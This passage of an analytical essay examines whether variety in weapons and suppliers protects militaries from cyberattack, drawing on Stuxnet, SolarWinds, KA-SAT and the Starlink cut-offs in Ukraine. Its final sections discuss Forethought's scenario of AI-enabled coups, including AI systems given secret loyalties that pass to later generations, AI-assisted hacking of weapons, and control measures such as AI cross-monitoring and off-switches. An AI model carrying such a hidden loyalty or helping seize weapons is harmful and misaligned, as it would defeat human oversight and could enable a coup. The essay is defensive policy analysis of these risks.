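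Differences in equipment may have protected part of the plant from Stuxnet, which would directly support the argument from variety. The worst losses were in one section, while a neighbouring section with almost 3,000 centrifuges showed no obvious widespread damage. Albright and colleagues suggest that the second section may have had too few of the motor drives that triggered the attack. Iran bought drives through smugglers and had changed suppliers several times, so the drives may have varied between sections. But Stuxnet may instead have failed to reach the second section, or staff may have replaced broken machines there before inspectors noticed.

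### Plants that resemble each other

Langner warns that an attack like Stuxnet could work more than once. Natanz was a secret plant with improvised controls, whereas power stations and chemical plants mostly use standard control systems from a few vendors, sometimes in identical configurations. An engineer who understands the control system in one power station can apply most of that knowledge to another that uses the same product and version.

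Langner expects future attackers to accept cruder, less reliable attacks in exchange for more targets. Disabling one electrical substation is nearly pointless, but disabling many at once could bring down a grid. An attacker who doesn't mind being noticed can also skip much of the work that made Stuxnet expensive.

A toolkit called Pipedream, which US agencies disclosed in April 2022, was a step in that direction. Part of it targeted software that many manufacturers build into their industrial controllers, so the same tools could be used against different brands. Pipedream is the best evidence against treating Stuxnet as proof that every target needs its own attack, but the evidence is incomplete because nobody is known to have damaged anything with Pipedream before the disclosure. Such a toolkit makes it easier to get into a controller, and perhaps to stop it, but someone who wants a particular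 physical effect still has to find out whether the controller runs a pump or a turbine, and what would happen if that machine ran too fast.

Copies of one weapon, such as the F-35, resemble Langner's standard power stations. But a fighter and a missile may differ as much as a power station and an enrichment plant, even if they run the same operating system. The need to adapt an attack to each design therefore protects a force much better against attacks that spread between different platforms than against attacks that spread among copies of one platform.

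### 18,000 customers and about a hundred victims

The American company SolarWinds sells Orion, software that organisations use to monitor their computer networks. In 2020 intruders inserted a backdoor into several Orion updates, which customers then downloaded. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2021) attributed the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

Kevin Mandia, head of the security company FireEye, told the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021) that the intruders had put harmless code into the product in October 2019 to test whether it would reach customers. Updates containing the backdoor followed between March and June 2020, and nobody found it until December.

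Published counts of the victims differ because they measure different things. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* reports that up to 18,000 customers downloaded the backdoored software, but estimates that the intruders used the backdoor to hack fewer than 100 of them. Anne Neuberger, the White House official in charge of the response, counted about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, according to HSToday's *Neuberger*. Wales (2021), then acting head of CISA, confirmed to the Senate that the intruders had taken data from nine agencies or moved through their networks.

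| What was counted | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who downloaded an affected update | up to 18,000 | SolarWinds |
| Computer systems the SVR could spy on or potentially disrupt | more than 16,000 | White House |
| Customers hacked through the backdoor | fewer than 100 | SolarWinds |
| Companies compromised | about 100 | Neuberger |
| Federal agencies compromised | 9 | Neuberger, Wales |

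The government's total is probably higher than the company's because it covers the whole campaign. Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the hearing, noted that some of the victims did not use SolarWinds' products.

By the government's count, the number of organisations the intruders exploited was about 0.6% of the number that had downloaded the update. Technical obstacles explain at most a small part of the gap. The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack* reports that many customers never installed the update, and that others installed it on networks with no internet connection, where the backdoor couldn't contact its controllers. Neither obstacle has much to do with variety, and the White House still thought the SVR could reach more than 16,000 systems.

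The main reason seems to be that the intruders wanted only a few victims. Mandia described the infected organisations as a "menu" to choose from, and thought the intruders cared more about staying hidden than about completing any one mission. George Kurtz, the head of CrowdStrike, told the same hearing that the intruders had been selective about where they activated the backdoor. In the networks they chose, they mostly sought emails and documents, which fits the government's view that they were gathering intelligence.

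Every additional victim would have made discovery more likely, and a single victim, FireEye, eventually uncovered the operation. The company noticed an intrusion into its own network and assigned almost 100 people to investigate. They traced it to the SolarWinds update only after running out of other leads.

The intruders also put a lot of work into each victim. They set up separate internet addresses for each one, which made the scale of the campaign harder to see. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the senators that the company believed at least 1,000 engineers had worked on the operation. That is a rough guess, and Microsoft had some interest in making the intruders look formidable, since Kurtz blamed weaknesses in its products for part of their success. The work was meant to keep the campaign secret, and an attacker who planned to strike everyone on the same day could skip much of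 it.

SolarWinds is weak evidence that variety limits what an attacker can do. It is better evidence that attackers can exploit chokepoints, because one company's update gave the SVR a way into thousands of organisations with little else in common. Warner warned that the intruders could have been far more destructive if they had wanted to. His Republican counterpart, Marco Rubio, agreed that an operation on this scale could have caused mass chaos, but stressed that the facts pointed to spying. Nobody tried to shut down all those networks, so it is unknown how many would have failed or how quickly they would have recovered.

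### The Pentagon's 560 copies

SolarWinds listed all five military services, the Pentagon and the National Security Agency among its customers, according to Marine Corps Times' *Reported Russian hack of US systems has implications for DoD network security* (2020). David McKeown, the Pentagon's chief information security officer, disclosed at a hearing in April 2021 that 560 of the Pentagon's 1,500 copies of SolarWinds' software contained the backdoor, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on Future Cybersecurity Architectures* (2021).

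The backdoor had therefore reached 37% of the Pentagon's copies. The other 940 ran versions without it. This variety among versions of a single product limited the backdoor's reach, even though every copy came from the same supplier. A more patient attacker could have kept the backdoor in later updates until more copies had it.

McKeown testified that the Pentagon's sensors had found no sign that anyone had used the backdoor, and that specialist teams had searched some networks more thoroughly with the same result. This is plausible given how few organisations the intruders exploited, but it isn't conclusive, because they were good at avoiding notice. In the networks they exploited, they stole credentials and logged in as employees, and the government's cyber defences had missed the campaign for months. By the time the Pentagon searched, though, it knew what to look for.

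Even if the SVR had used all 560 copies, it would not have commanded any weapons. Orion monitors networks, so the intruders could have spied on those networks, disrupted them or looked for a way into something more valuable. To command a weapon, they would have needed a connection to it and the kind of knowledge that Stuxnet's makers had about Natanz.

Rob Joyce, the NSA's director of cybersecurity, said the Pentagon responded quickly because it had central control over the defence of its networks. According to Federal News Network, the Pentagon could issue a single order for the services to install a patch, check for intruders and report back. That is an advantage over the slow search for Trimble's receivers, but it also creates another chokepoint. Anyone who could forge such an order, or tamper with the patch, might quickly reach many military networks.

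## Satellite links cut in Ukraine and in US Navy tests

A satellite internet company can legitimately send commands to the modems on its network and decide which of them may connect, so it doesn't have to smuggle code onto other people's computers as the makers of Stuxnet and the SolarWinds intruders did. Since 2022, sabotage, an accident and deliberate decisions have each cut a satellite link used by military users whose equipment had little else in common.

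### The attack on KA-SAT

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, tens of thousands of modems across Europe lost their connection to KA-SAT, a satellite broadband service owned by the American company Viasat. Britain, the United States and the European Union later blamed Russia, according to *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, a case file from the NATO-linked cyber defence centre CCDCOE.

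Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) describes two overlapping attacks. At about 03:02 UTC, modems inside Ukraine began flooding the network with traffic, which made it hard for other modems to stay connected. Intruders also used a misconfigured remote-access device to enter the part of the network that technicians use to run the service. From there they sent ordinary management commands to a large number of household modems at once, overwriting data that the modems needed to connect. Modem losses were heaviest for about 45 minutes, starting at about 04:15.

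The security company SentinelOne thought this was probably a supply-chain attack that used a program to wipe the memory of modems and routers. Viasat confirmed that the intruders used such a program but found no tampering with the modems' official software or its usual updates. If Viasat is right, nobody had planted a backdoor in the modems, and the intruders didn't need one because Viasat's own management tools were enough.

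The attack reached only one consumer section of the network, which a subsidiary of the previous owner still ran for Viasat. The satellite and Viasat's other networks were unaffected. Government customers and users on the move, whom Viasat managed directly, kept their service through the same satellite. Separate management seems to have protected them.

Within that section, it didn't matter what a modem was connected to. About 5,800 wind turbines in Germany lost remote monitoring and control for several weeks. The intruders could cause this without knowing anything about turbines, or even that any were connected. Stuxnet took years of preparation to damage one type of centrifuge, but its makers wanted to control the machinery.

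Accounts conflict on how much harm Ukraine's army suffered. CCDCOE reports that the military and government agencies used some of the disabled modems. This does not contradict Viasat's statement about government customers, since Ukrainian units could have bought the consumer service through a distributor. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, spoke in March 2022 of a "huge loss in communications" at the start of the war. Later that year he told the journalist Kim Zetter that the effect on military communications had not been huge, because the army mainly used landlines and kept satellite links as a backup. Both statements came from a government at war, so neither is ideal evidence. If the later one is right, the army's older equipment protected it.

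The attack did no permanent damage, but recovery was slow. A factory reset could restore a modem, and Viasat repaired some over the air, but it often found it quicker to replace them. It had shipped nearly 30,000 new modems by the end of March, and thousands of customers were still offline in May.

### The Navy's drone boats

In August 2025, a worldwide outage of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, left about two dozen US Navy drone boats drifting off California for almost an hour during a test. *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon's growing reliance on SpaceX* (Jeans, 2026) reports, citing internal Navy documents, that connection problems disrupted several tests, including this one.

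Starlink has close to 10,000 satellites, so an enemy who shot down a few dozen would probably do little harm. This redundancy didn't prevent the outage, because all the satellites belong to one network. The Navy's programme includes boats from at least two companies, BlackSea and Saronic. If the test used boats from both, buying from two companies didn't protect the Navy from the outage either.

Adding communications suppliers helps only if their equipment works. In tests in April 2025, Starlink could not reliably carry enough data to control several boats and aircraft at once, but the Navy also blamed Silvus radios and a Viasat network system in its safety report. Bryan Clark, an expert on autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute, told Jeans that Starlink is cheap and available everywhere, which justifies the risk of an outage. That seems reasonable for an hour's interruption to a test,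 but less so if someone can choose when the interruption happens and how long it lasts.

### How SpaceX disconnected Russian terminals

SpaceX has never officially sold Starlink in Russia. Russian forces bought terminals through middlemen and activated them in the names of people in other countries. The Insider's *No connection* reports that infantry used them for calls and maps of the battle, and artillery crews used them to watch video from reconnaissance drones. Some troops mounted terminals on horses to provide mobile internet access.

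From late 2025, Russian units also fitted Starlink terminals to attack drones. The Molniya, a cheap drone made partly of plywood and foam, has an average range of 30 kilometres. With Starlink, operators could use it against vehicles much further behind the front, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026). The BM-35, a faster drone with a different design, reportedly flew up to 500 kilometres with a terminal. An infantry position, a horse and two different types of drone therefore all depended on the same company.

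Ukraine asked SpaceX to stop Russian forces from using its satellite terminals. By 31 January 2026, terminals moving faster than about 90 kilometres an hour were losing their connection, which made them much less useful on drones. On 2 February, the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that only terminals on an approved list would work in Ukraine. Soldiers registered theirs through the army's battlefield software, and civilians used public service centres or a government website. Fedorov reported on 5 February that the first approved terminals were working and the Russian ones were blocked.

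This staged introduction explains why sources give different dates for the cut-off. BBC News' *Musk cuts Starlink access for Russian forces* (2026) gives 1 February, while *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war*, from the Polish research centre OSW, gives 5 February.

TWZ's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk's Starlink Restrictions* reports that SpaceX blocked every terminal Ukraine had not approved, including some Ukrainian army terminals that nobody had registered yet. SpaceX therefore didn't have to find the Russian terminals individually. Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, said this caused his side no serious problems.

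The number of terminals Russia lost is unknown. Ukrainian activists identified 2,425 of them through a deception that began after the cut-off, so the total was probably higher. Ukraine had about 200,000 terminals. Only half had come through official channels, but many of the rest belonged to Ukrainians.

### How badly it hurt

The first Ukrainian accounts described a large effect. Beskrestnov called the cutoff a disaster for the Russians and said that all their command of troops had collapsed. A Ukrainian drone operator with the callsign Giovanni told BBC News that he thought the Russians had lost half their offensive capacity. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, estimated that Russian drone attacks near the front became 20 to 40% less effective. Other Ukrainian soldiers noticed little difference, and one said that the shelling and drone attacks continued as before.

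The drop in combat engagements is weaker evidence that the cut-off had a large effect than it first appears. Ukraine's General Staff recorded 338 engagements on 1 February and no more than 200 on any day from 2 to 8 February, but The Insider gives an average of about 180 Russian attacks a day for January and February. So 1 February was exceptionally violent, and much of the drop was a return to normal. The drop also began three days before the cut-off, if OSW's date is right.

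Claims about territory vary just as widely. Calculations from Institute for the Study of War data suggest that Ukraine retook more than 200 square kilometres in under a week, while a more conservative estimate is 49. Vladyslav Voloshyn, a spokesman for Ukraine's Southern Command, disputed reports of a major counter-offensive and said his troops were clearing contested ground. OSW recorded Russian advances near Sloviansk, Lyman and Pokrovsk in the same days. Over the last two weeks of February, though, Ukraine took more territory than it lost for the first time since 2023, according to Kitachayev (2026), in *1 Month In, How Has Starlink Shutdown Impacted Russia's War Effort?*.

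Other things changed besides Starlink. The Insider mentions that Ukraine had moved large forces to the area where it attacked. Kolomychenko (2026), in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?*, points out that on 10 February Russia's own censor decided to slow down Telegram, a messaging app that many units used to share coordinates and drone footage. That decision came too late to explain how the Ukrainian attack began, on 8 or 9 February, but it may have helped the attack later.

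Kolomychenko expected inconvenience and inefficiency rather than a collapse of command, because Russian troops still had military radios and cables. That forecast fits the evidence better than either the talk of disaster or the Russian defence ministry's claim that the cut-off had no effect. The loss affected infantry and drone crews near the front more, because they had fewer alternatives than command posts and rear bases, which could use wired connections or fixed satellite dishes.

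The effect is clearest for drones controlled through Starlink. Rubikon, the Russian unit best known for using them, had regularly published videos of attacks far behind the front, but The Insider found none from the start of February onwards. Ukrainian soldiers also noticed that Molniya drones had stopped hitting their supply routes in one region. Having different kinds of drone didn't help Russia when they all carried the same terminal. It could keep attacking because it had other weapons that didn't need Starlink, such as glide bombs, drones on fibre-optic cables and groups of drones that relay signals to each other.

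### Nine months of substitutes

Russian units found basic substitutes within days. By 9 February they were receiving large deliveries of terminals for two older Russian satellite systems, Yamal and Express. Troops complained that they needed an internet connection to find the setup code for a Yamal dish, that wind and snow knocked the dish out of position, and that in practice it was only fast enough for messages. Other troops went back to field telephones, or built chains of modems, Wi-Fi bridges and relay stations, which CEPA, a US think tank, expected to become more common.

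The substitutes also put their users in danger. A Ukrainian soldier told BBC News that the Russians' return to radio had made their actions easier to understand. Large dishes often gave away the position of command posts, and Ukrainian drones attacked the antennas of the Wi-Fi bridges. The activists identified the 2,425 terminals by posing as a service that could reconnect them, and Ukrainian artillery and drones then attacked many of those near the front. Cutting the satellite links had led to interception because people who lost a good link were less careful about what they used instead.

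Forecasts of how long Russia would need to adapt ranged from about three months to five years, probably because a workable link is far easier to build than one as good as Starlink. In April, Russia lost ground over a whole month for the first time since summer 2024. *Ukrainian battlefield gains expose Russia's communications problems* (Sedlák, 2026) mainly blames Russia's communications for the loss. By then Russian troops were reportedly receiving new domestic terminals in large numbers. In June they were advancing again in Kostyantynivka, the main target of their summer offensive. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, July 1, 2026* (2026), they made about three-quarters of their gains in the city that month, although they had not secured much of the area. Many things affect such a battle, but the loss of Starlink had not stopped the Russian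 army from attacking.

Russia's long-term answer is Rassvet, its own network of satellites in low orbit. Russia launched 16 of them in March, and 12 reached a useful height. Those 12 gave Russian forces up to an hour and a half of connection a day over Ukraine, in two periods, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 31, 2026* (2026). A second batch of 16, launched in July, appears to have failed. Beskrestnov estimated that continuous service would need at least 200 to 300 satellites. At the pace of recent years, Russia could launch at most about 32 a year, so even 200 would take more than six years if every one worked.

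But an army can use a link that works for only part of the day if it plans around the gaps. *As Starlink Falters for Ukraine, Russia's Rival Rassvet Network Is Already Flying* (Kirichenko, 2026) reported in October that Russia was using Rassvet to steer drones over the front. Ukrainian military intelligence confirmed in November that Russia was using it for military communications, according to *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine* (Flynn, 2026). *Defence Intelligence of Ukraine* (Militarnyi, 2026) adds that Rassvet made strike drones more accurate.

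The cut-off was also limited by location, so it did not cover the whole Russian army. Militarnyi's *Russia's Africa Corps Uses Starlink in Mali Despite No Official Launch* (2026) reports that Russian troops in Mali were still using Starlink in December.

### The same power turned on Ukraine

In October 2026 Ukraine lost part of its own satellite service. Many of its attack and interceptor drones used Starshield, a military version of Starlink that SpaceX provides mainly to the Pentagon. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) explains that Starshield had let Ukrainian terminals keep working despite the speed limits imposed on the Russians. On 14 October Ukraine's military command reported that drones were losing their Starshield connection above 160 kilometres an hour. The next day the limit fell to between 60 and 80, and a day later it rose again.

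*Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026) reports that an open-source monitoring project recorded 71% fewer Ukrainian hits on Russian equipment on the first day than the daily average for the previous month. One commander said his unit lost drones worth more than $1 million in the first night. A single day's count could be misleading, as the Russian figure for 1 February was, but this one is measured against a month's average.

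Few terminals were involved. Pentagon contracts reported by the end of 2024 covered about 3,000 Starshield terminals in Ukraine, equal to about 1.5% of the 200,000 Starlink terminals there a year later. The number of Starshield terminals may have grown since. As with the CrowdStrike outage, counting the affected machines would have understated the damage.

Ukraine also couldn't find out for certain who had done this. Two American officials and a Western one said the order came from inside the White House, which was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). A senior American official denied that the president had made any such request. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the US government controls Starshield and decides on any limits. The restrictions ended on 24 October,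 but President Zelensky announced on 12 November that they were back. By the end of November, service was normal over territory Ukraine held but still limited over occupied land, according to h.ua's *Зеленський* (2026). *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Kyiv said SpaceX had cited a technical problem.

A supplier can therefore weaken a customer's weapons and make it look like a fault, just as Crypto AG could pass off a weak cipher as an ageing design. It can also weaken them only partly, to put pressure on a government without wrecking its army. For example, a speed limit on satellite terminals stops fast drones but leaves a command post's video calls working.

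### Management channels as chokepoints

None of these events involved a hidden implant. A technician who took a Starlink terminal apart in January 2026 would have found nothing suspicious, because the ability to disconnect it was part of the service. The practical difference is that a backdoor gives this ability to whoever planted it, while a management channel gives it to the supplier, any government that can give the supplier orders, and intruders who break in, as happened on KA-SAT.

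| Event | Who lost service | Time to take effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| KA-SAT, February 2022 | Tens of thousands of users in one consumer section | About 45 minutes for the heaviest losses | Prompt for some, over two months for thousands |
| Navy test, August 2025 | Starlink users worldwide, including about two dozen boats | Not published | Almost an hour |
| Russian forces, February 2026 | Users of unapproved terminals across Ukraine | Up to five days | Basic links within days, no equal substitute after nine months |
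| Ukrainian forces, October 2026 | Users of fast-moving Starshield terminals | Less than a day | Ten days, then new limits |

Suppliers can act through these channels much faster than by patching the software of deployed weapons or withdrawing support for the F-35. A satellite modem must be online to be useful, so the supplier can reach it whenever it is in use. Registering Ukrainian users took up most of the five days in February, so SpaceX could presumably have switched off every terminal in the country sooner.

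The approved list also cut off service selectively, which false data from GPS satellites would not do. Ukraine's army stayed online while Russia's lost service in the same areas. A usurper who commanded a few units would want this ability, to stop the rest from coordinating. A register linking terminals to their military users would make this easier, since whoever controlled it could remove chosen brigades. Russian units' communications were most limited in the first few days, and a coup may not last much longer than that.

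In those first days, units that had lost Starlink still had their rifles, guns and most of their drones, and the Russian army went on capturing villages. Cutting the link would therefore help a usurper most against a force of remotely operated weapons, which are useless without it, and least against soldiers who already know what they are meant to do.

### Why the result was denial

Nobody took command of a weapon in any of these cases, partly because nobody seems to have wanted to. Viasat believed the KA-SAT intruders meant to interrupt the service, SpaceX wanted Russian drones to stop flying, and the Navy's outage had no known attacker. The cases therefore can't prove that taking command was impossible.

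Taking control of the drones would have been harder than disconnecting them. A satellite company carries messages between an operator and a drone, and can stop them without understanding them. To steer the drone, it would have to send messages that the drone's software accepts as coming from its operator. If the operator encrypts the commands before they reach the terminal, the company sees only scrambled data. Even without encryption, it would need to learn the command format for each type of drone, so the differences between a Molniya and a BM-35 would matter, although they did not when SpaceX disconnected both.

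SpaceX can intercept some information. Ivan Stupak, a Ukrainian military analyst, told Kitachayev that the company's system shows where a terminal is, even if it is registered under a false name. An army that connects every trench to one supplier gives that supplier a fairly good map of its positions.

How a weapon behaves after losing its link depends on how its designers prepared for the loss. The Navy's boats drifted until the connection came back. Kuragina sees no full alternative to Starshield for Ukraine in the near future, and thinks the most realistic course is to combine several communications channels with drones that can operate on their own. Such drones would keep working after a supplier cut them off, but their owners would depend on the software that chooses the targets. A backdoor in that software could let an attacker command the drones without the operator's link.

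## Weapons designed by AI, and attackers assisted by it

A drone that chooses its own targets can keep fighting after someone cuts its satellite link, and it has no pilot who might refuse an order. In Forethought's 2025 scenario of a coup by hacking, the army has many such machines. Forethought does not think anyone could carry out this coup against today's forces. Hackers can already get into military systems, but too few weapons operate without people for a hack to put someone in power.

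Forethought expects this to change, because AI may speed up weapons research so much that governments rush autonomous weapons into service for fear of falling behind. An attacker who broke into many of these weapons at once could command some and disable others. In one illustration, only a president and a few senior officials can use the government's best hacking AI. When the legislature opposes the president, he uses that AI to break into a wide range of military systems, shuts some down and imposes martial law with the rest.

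Forethought admits that hacking so many systems at once may seem implausible, but describes two ways it could happen. A small group with far better AI than anyone else might find many unrelated flaws at the same time and attack each kind of weapon separately. Or the weapons might be less varied than they look. If one AI project (a company or government programme that develops the most advanced AI) is much better at weapons research than its rivals, its AI might design most of the force's weapons. Working in a hurry, that AI might reuse methods and software across weapons, so a few flaws would be enough to compromise most of them.

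The first answer applies even if the weapons share nothing. In the worked example of twenty separate platforms, an attacker with a 30% chance against each had a 4.8% chance of capturing at least ten. If better AI raised the chance against each platform to 50%, the chance of capturing at least ten would rise to 59%. Variety therefore protects a force well only while most attacks on individual platforms fail.

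The second answer describes a common-mode failure, in which different weapons share a flaw because they share a designer. An inspector who took two such weapons apart might find different chips and different contractors' names but miss the flaw in both programs. This depends on one project having a large lead, however, and by Forethought's own count, three companies had each led a demanding AI benchmark at some point by April 2025.

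Forethought also describes AI with a secret loyalty, which is closer to a supply-chain backdoor than hacking is. The head of an AI company could have the company's AI systems build a hidden loyalty into the next generation. That generation would pass it on to later ones, including those that control weapons. This would remove most of the work of adapting the backdoor to each weapon, because an AI that operates a weapon can already aim and fire it, and may need only an order. In 2025 Forethought considered AI deception basic and easy to discover, but expected secret loyalties to become much harder to detect. If the leading project also has the best tools for detecting them, others may be unable to check its work.

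### How much of the force is enough

Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions, and Tom Davidson, who wrote the scenario with two colleagues, thinks a plotter might need only a small part of an automated force. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, he suggests that 10% of a military's AI systems would be enough if they were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90% did nothing during the crisis. He draws on *Seizing Power*, in which the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that plotters win by convincing soldiers that the coup has already succeeded, because nobody wants to be on the losing side. A small force that holds the radio station and the main government buildings can create that impression.

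If an attacker needed only two platforms out of twenty, variety would help them even more than in the worked example. With twenty independent attempts, each with a 30% chance of success, at least two would succeed about 99% of the time.

But the 10% figure depends on what the other 90% does. Singh was explaining the behavior of soldiers, who watch what other soldiers do. An autonomous weapon would do whatever its designers had decided it should do in a constitutional crisis. If they had designed it to stand down, as in Davidson's example, the plotter would not need to compromise it. If they had designed it to defend the legislature, the plotter would also have to disable it, though disabling a weapon is usually easier than taking control of it. Davidson also notes that coups are very rare in robust democracies, so the cases in which a few battalions were enough may be a poor guide to what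 a plotter would need there.

### Several suppliers and divided control

Forethought recommends auditing AI systems for secret loyalties. It also wants governments to buy military AI from several independent suppliers, so that corrupting one would not be enough for a coup. It adds that the suppliers must not all build their products with AI from a single project, because that project could then corrupt every product. The compiler that all the Californian students used in 1986 created the same problem.

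Whether different models are independent depends on the threat. A loyalty that a company's chief executive plants in its models would probably stay there, unless other companies used those models to write code or train their own AI. Using several suppliers would therefore protect against it, but would protect less well against accidental flaws. Scientific American reports that every AI model fails in its own characteristic ways, but when researchers gave one programming task to AI agents from several companies, many of the agents made the same mistake.

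There may also be too few suppliers. If 10% of a force is enough for a coup, every supplier's share must be smaller than that, which requires more than ten suppliers. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Pentagon now uses models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia. With equal shares, each of the four would provide 25%. The real shares could be very uneven, because the people who build applications choose the model, and they may all prefer the best one. Buying from four companies would then help mainly if AI from the other three noticed an attack and resisted it. Forethought suggests having AI systems from different projects monitor one another.

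Another remedy is to divide control of the weapons. Different officers could each command a small group of them, or any large operation could require several people's approval. This would make it harder for a president or a general to start a coup by giving orders. It would protect less against a hacker or a hidden loyalty, since both bypass the chain of command, unless each weapon checked the approvals with hardware the attacker had not compromised.

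Forethought also wants autonomous weapons to have a remote off-switch that people control and that works without the AI's cooperation. One switch for all the weapons would be another chokepoint. The president in Forethought's illustration needs to disable the weapons he can't command, and this switch would let him. Separate switches for each unit would be safer against him but slower to use against a real takeover.

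### What AI does to adaptation work

In most of the cases so far, the need to adapt an attack to each weapon has been the best protection against attackers who want to command the weapons. AI is making some of that work easier. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not tell how much better the model was than earlier ones at finding flaws in practice.

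That pattern suits someone who has planted a backdoor better than it suits the hacker in Forethought's scenario. The hacker has to find flaws in many kinds of weapon, whereas someone who planted a flaw knows where it is and mainly needs help using it.

Forethought worried that a small group would have such abilities to itself. Something a little like this happened for about two months, when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The National Security Agency reportedly got access too, according to The Record's *Pentagon grapples with securing AI as it moves toward autonomous warfare*. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Forethought recommends giving defenders early access like this, but doing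 so also gives a head start to any plotter who works for one of them.

Attackers also have to understand software without its source code, the readable version that programmers write. 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026) describes hobbyists using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, which used to take teams of volunteers years. In October the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced it was closing because AI had ruined the community side of the work. Someone with a copy of a missile's software might save a similar amount of time working out what it does.

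TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that decompiling games suits AI agents because a computer can check the result against the original game. An attacker would have no such automatic way to check whether an altered guidance program will send a real missile where they want it to go, which weakens the comparison with games.

Even a partial improvement could matter a lot. In the earlier example of a component shared by twelve platforms, raising each adaptation's chance of success from 50% to 70% would increase the attacker's chance of commanding at least ten of them from 0.6% to 7.6%.

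Adapting software to cheap drones may already be easy. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, reports that fitting new AI software to Ukraine's handmade, 3D-printed and factory-made drones takes hours of engineering work. Those engineers work on behalf of the drones' owners and have the drones in front of them, but hours is still far less than the years that went into Stuxnet. The drones may also have important parts in common. Investigators have found Nvidia's Jetson processors, which run AI on board, in both Russian and Ukrainian drones.

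### Secret designs, isolated networks and defenders

Anyone can buy a video game and run it as often as they like, but a foreign attacker would have to steal a missile's software and then, like Stuxnet's makers, would probably need real equipment to find out what a change does. An attacker's AI may also have little data to learn from. Steckler quotes the manager of an Army AI project, who said in 2024 that the data was in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabelled. The Navy captures only a tiny percentage of the data its warships produce. If the equipment's owners have so little usable data, a foreign attacker presumably has less.

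Forethought most fears heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, and secrecy is a much weaker obstacle for them. A company whose AI had designed a missile might have the plans, the source code and a simulator, and a president might get access to a test range as well.

Isolated networks are a bigger problem for every attacker, because one who can't reach a weapon during the attack has to rely on whatever AI fits inside it. Steckler reports that the best object-detection models for such devices perform roughly 30% worse than their laboratory versions, and that models that reason take far longer to decide than combat allows. For now, AI probably helps attackers more with preparing an attack than with directing it.

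Defenders can use the same tools, and shared components sometimes work in their favour. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which Claude wrote security proofs for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. A computer can check every step of these proofs. Such work used to be too expensive for most software. Experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of one small operating system. One proof covers every weapon that uses the same version of a library, so a force that uses fewer different libraries needs fewer proofs.

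A proof covers only the properties someone chose to prove. One of the new proofs, for a library for RISC-V chips, shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That rules out a common kind of accidental flaw, but a planted function that responds to a secret command need not cause a memory error. A proof about software also won't reveal a chip that has been tampered with, and a weapon doesn't benefit from repaired software until it is installed. Lohn examined nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and found no single answer to which side AI would help more.

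### Maven as a shared layer

The AI that American forces share most widely today is probably in their headquarters rather than their weapons. The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines intelligence data and helps staff find targets and plan strikes. The Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). NATO has acquired it too (Wei and Shu, 2026, *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*).

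Someone who compromised Maven might be able to read what several services know and what they plan to attack. Shutting Maven down would slow those services considerably. Steckler cites an official who said that computer vision had raised the number of targets processed from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude had raised it to 5,000. The aircraft and missiles would still work, though, and commanders could return to slower methods if they still had enough of the old systems and enough people who knew how to use them.

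An attacker would have to deceive Maven's users to command weapons through it. A false target could be enough, because pilots and missile crews already know how to operate their own equipment. The deception is more likely to work if few people examine each target. Stan reports that Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. That is about 14 seconds per strike. Sankar has a commercial interest in the claim, and he denies that AI picks the targets.

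Human checks can fail even without an attacker. Steckler reports that a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 175 children and teachers. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) cites press reports attributing the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released its findings, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. If old data can lead a force to attack the wrong building, false data presumably can too. This would be a clumsy way to carry out a coup, though, because crews ordered to bomb their own capital would probably ask questions.

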